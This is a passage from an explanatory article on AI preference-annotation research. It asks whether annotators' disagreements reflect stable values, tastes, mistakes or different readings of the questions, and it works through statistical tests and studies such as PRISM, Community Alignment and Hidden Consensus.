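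Part of this spread must be chance, because each average includes only a few choices. About 70% of the prompts involved the two dimensions, so a participant saw about 14 such prompts, or seven per dimension if the split was even. The researchers left out choices of the default answer, so a typical American had about three usable choices per dimension. If people picked at random among the remaining responses, 55% would still have averages away from the midpoint on both dimensions after three choices on each.

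A stronger test would divide each person's choices into two halves and check whether a traditional score on one half predicts a traditional score on the other. If any two choices by the same person have a correlation of $r$, two averages of $k$ choices each have an expected correlation of:

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

If single choices have a correlation of 0.1, two averages of three choices each have a correlation of only 0.25, while two averages of 33 choices each have a correlation of 0.79. Half of the annotators in Community Alignment made at least 67 comparisons, so the dataset could reveal even values that only weakly affect each choice, if enough of those comparisons involved the same value.

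Kirk and colleagues found that what PRISM participants said they valued in a chatbot correlated only weakly with what they said influenced their choices. Before their conversations, participants rated how much they cared about features such as factuality, creativity and whether a chatbot reflects their values. After each conversation, they rated how much the same features had influenced their choice of the best answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the subject of the conversation, the available models or the design of the task may explain the weak correlations. Participants also disagreed about how much it matters that a chatbot reflects their values. They rated its importance at 54 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 26, whereas factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89 and varied less.

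Consistency across prompts doesn't separate values from taste, because someone who likes long answers will also be consistent. When one of two replies is religious, researchers can tell these apart by making the religious reply longer for half of the prompts and shorter for the other half. A person who cares about faith should keep choosing the religious replies, while a person who likes long answers should switch to whichever reply is longer. The same approach works for headings, bullet points and tone.

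### Reasons that annotators give

Asking people to explain their choices gives more direct evidence. Community Alignment includes a written reason for 44% of its comparisons. One annotator liked a response because its advice was measured and it recognized that every child develops at their own pace. The choice alone would not show that this reason is partly about tone and partly about how to treat children.

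Before the large survey, Zhang and colleagues asked about 200 people in each of the five countries to write the answers they would want to four prompts. The researchers then sorted the answers by the values reflected in them. The contrasts between traditional and secular values and between security and self-expression stood out. This is useful evidence that values affect what people want from ordinary conversations, because participants were not limited to a model's responses. But the samples were small and unrepresentative, and the researchers had already chosen these dimensions when they sorted the answers.

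VariErr NLI, a 2024 dataset for natural language inference (NLI), adds a second step to annotation. Annotators first label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and explain their labels. They then judge whether their own and other people's explanations are valid. If someone rejects their own earlier explanation, the label was probably an error. If valid explanations support two different labels, the disagreement is legitimate.

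The same method could work for preference pairs. Suppose the grieving user had mentioned being an atheist. An annotator who overlooked this and chose the religious reply would probably withdraw their reason on a second reading, while one who believes that faith helps everyone would stand by it. Other people's judgments of a reason need more caution, because a majority may reject it only because they don't share it.

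Checking people's reasons for their preferences is better at finding mistakes than at identifying values. "I like short answers" is a valid reason, but it expresses a taste rather than a value. People may also choose for one reason and then invent a more respectable one, such as praising the accuracy of an answer they liked for its length.

### Whether groups understand the question alike

Annotators may also disagree because they interpret the same question differently, as in the earlier example of the word "helpful". A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in different groups. Without it, a difference between two groups' answers may not reflect a difference in what they care about.

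Differential item functioning analysis tests a single question for this problem by comparing people from two groups who have the same underlying attitude. If they still answer differently, the question works differently in the two groups.

Suppose annotators from groups A and B decide which of two replies to a grieving user is more helpful: a warm message or a list of support services. The warm message wins 70% of the votes in group A and 50% in group B. Researchers also measure how much each annotator values emotional support, using separate questions with concrete wording. Two very different results could produce the same votes:

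| | Value support highly | Pick warm reply if they value support less | Pick warm reply if they value support highly | Pick warm reply overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different values: group A | 75% | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| Different values: group B | 25% | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Different readings: group A | 50% | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Different readings: group B | 50% | 30% | 70% | 50% |

In the first two rows, people with the same attitude answer alike, and the groups differ only because more people in group A value emotional support. In the last two rows, each attitude is equally common in both groups, but members of group A are 20 percentage points more likely to pick the warm reply than members of group B with the same attitude, which may be because they read "helpful" as "supportive".

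With real data, researchers can fit a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{warm reply})=\sigma(a+b\,\theta+c\,G+d\,\theta G)$$

Here $\theta$ is a person's attitude score and $G$ is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. If $c$ and $d$ are both zero, people with the same attitude answer alike. A nonzero $c$ means that group A favors one reply more than expected, and a nonzero $d$ means that attitude relates to choice differently in the two groups.

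The test fails if the groups also understand the questions that measure the attitude differently. A difference may also come from something the researchers didn't measure, such as group B having better access to support services. The test therefore shows that the groups respond differently to a question, but researchers need interviews or written reasons to find out why.

It can also be hard to separate how people interpret a word from what they value. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may do so because they think a chatbot's job is to inform people. Defining the word in the instructions would show whether they accept the other meaning when asked to apply it. DICES partly does this by asking 16 specific safety questions. PRISM deliberately gives no guidelines about what makes a good answer, in order to collect subjective views, so its ratings include differences in both interpretation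 and values.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend differential item functioning analysis but don't include one in their main experiments. Without such tests on preference pairs, it is hard to say how much persistent disagreement comes from different readings of the question.

### Accepting both answers

People with different values may still find each other's choices acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Hidden Consensus* with 20 people in Malaysia and 107 prompts on subjects such as language, religion and work. Three participants judged each prompt. They marked each of three responses as acceptable or not, rather than choosing a winner, and gave a reason. One of the paper's examples is the year of Malaysia's independence. Some people would answer 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

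Participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time. From the reported totals, we can work out what would happen if they saw two of the three responses at random:

| One participant's view of two responses | Share |
|---|---|
| Both acceptable | 41% |
| Only one acceptable | 48% |
| Neither acceptable | 11% |

In about half of cases, then, acceptability alone would not determine a forced choice. Two people could choose different responses and both be content with either. Someone can find both responses acceptable and still have a firm favorite, so this isn't quite the same as a hidden tie. The study didn't collect favorites, so it can't show how often people who disagree in a forced choice would accept both responses.

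Chua and colleagues emphasize that for 79% of prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. This is weaker evidence of shared views than it may seem, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting each one at random at that rate would have produced a figure of about 80%. The written reasons are more informative. On whether a private company should use Malay, for example, all three participants accepted a response about practical business needs, and two also accepted one that discussed the tension between national identity and office norms.

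For a developer, whether people object to a reply or merely prefer another one can matter more than the size of the split. If 30% of people prefer the secular reply but are happy with the religious one, giving everyone the religious reply may work reasonably well, but it won't if that 30% find it offensive. Both populations could produce the same votes and the same loss floor.

### Formed preferences and real differences

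Sceptics can argue that much apparent disagreement about values comes from preferences that people construct on the spot. In research that Ghafouri and colleagues cite, people react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent. They may also choose one option over another but rate the second higher. If a preference depends on how the question is asked, repeating the question in the same way can make the preference look more settled than it is.

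The modest effects of demographics give the sceptics only weak evidence against values, because people of the same age, gender and nationality can have very different values. If half the people in every country firmly preferred religious replies and the other half firmly preferred secular ones, values would explain all of the disagreement and country none of it. The wide variation that Zhang and colleagues found within countries could reflect such differences in values, but it could also arise if people often chose at random. The consistency of each person's choices therefore matters more than the size of the differences between groups.

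The pluralist case is most convincing on subjects where people have a clear stake. The reaction of Black raters to a joke about lynching is hard to dismiss as carelessness or a formatting preference, even if knowledge of history explains part of it. The case is much weaker for ordinary requests where the responses differ mainly in length, which is the most common source of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

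Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some preferences are genuine and list four signs of them: they last over time, survive changes in wording, predict behavior and fit with related attitudes. For the grieving user, we could check whether an annotator still chooses the religious reply a month later, and after we rewrite both replies to the same length. We could also check whether they prefer religious answers on other subjects, and whether they would pick a chatbot that gives such answers for their own use. An annotator who chose the religious reply only because it was longer would still choose it a month later, but not once the replies were the same length. One who reads "helpful" as "comforting" might choose it both times, but should switch if the instructions ask for practical advice and only the secular reply gives it.
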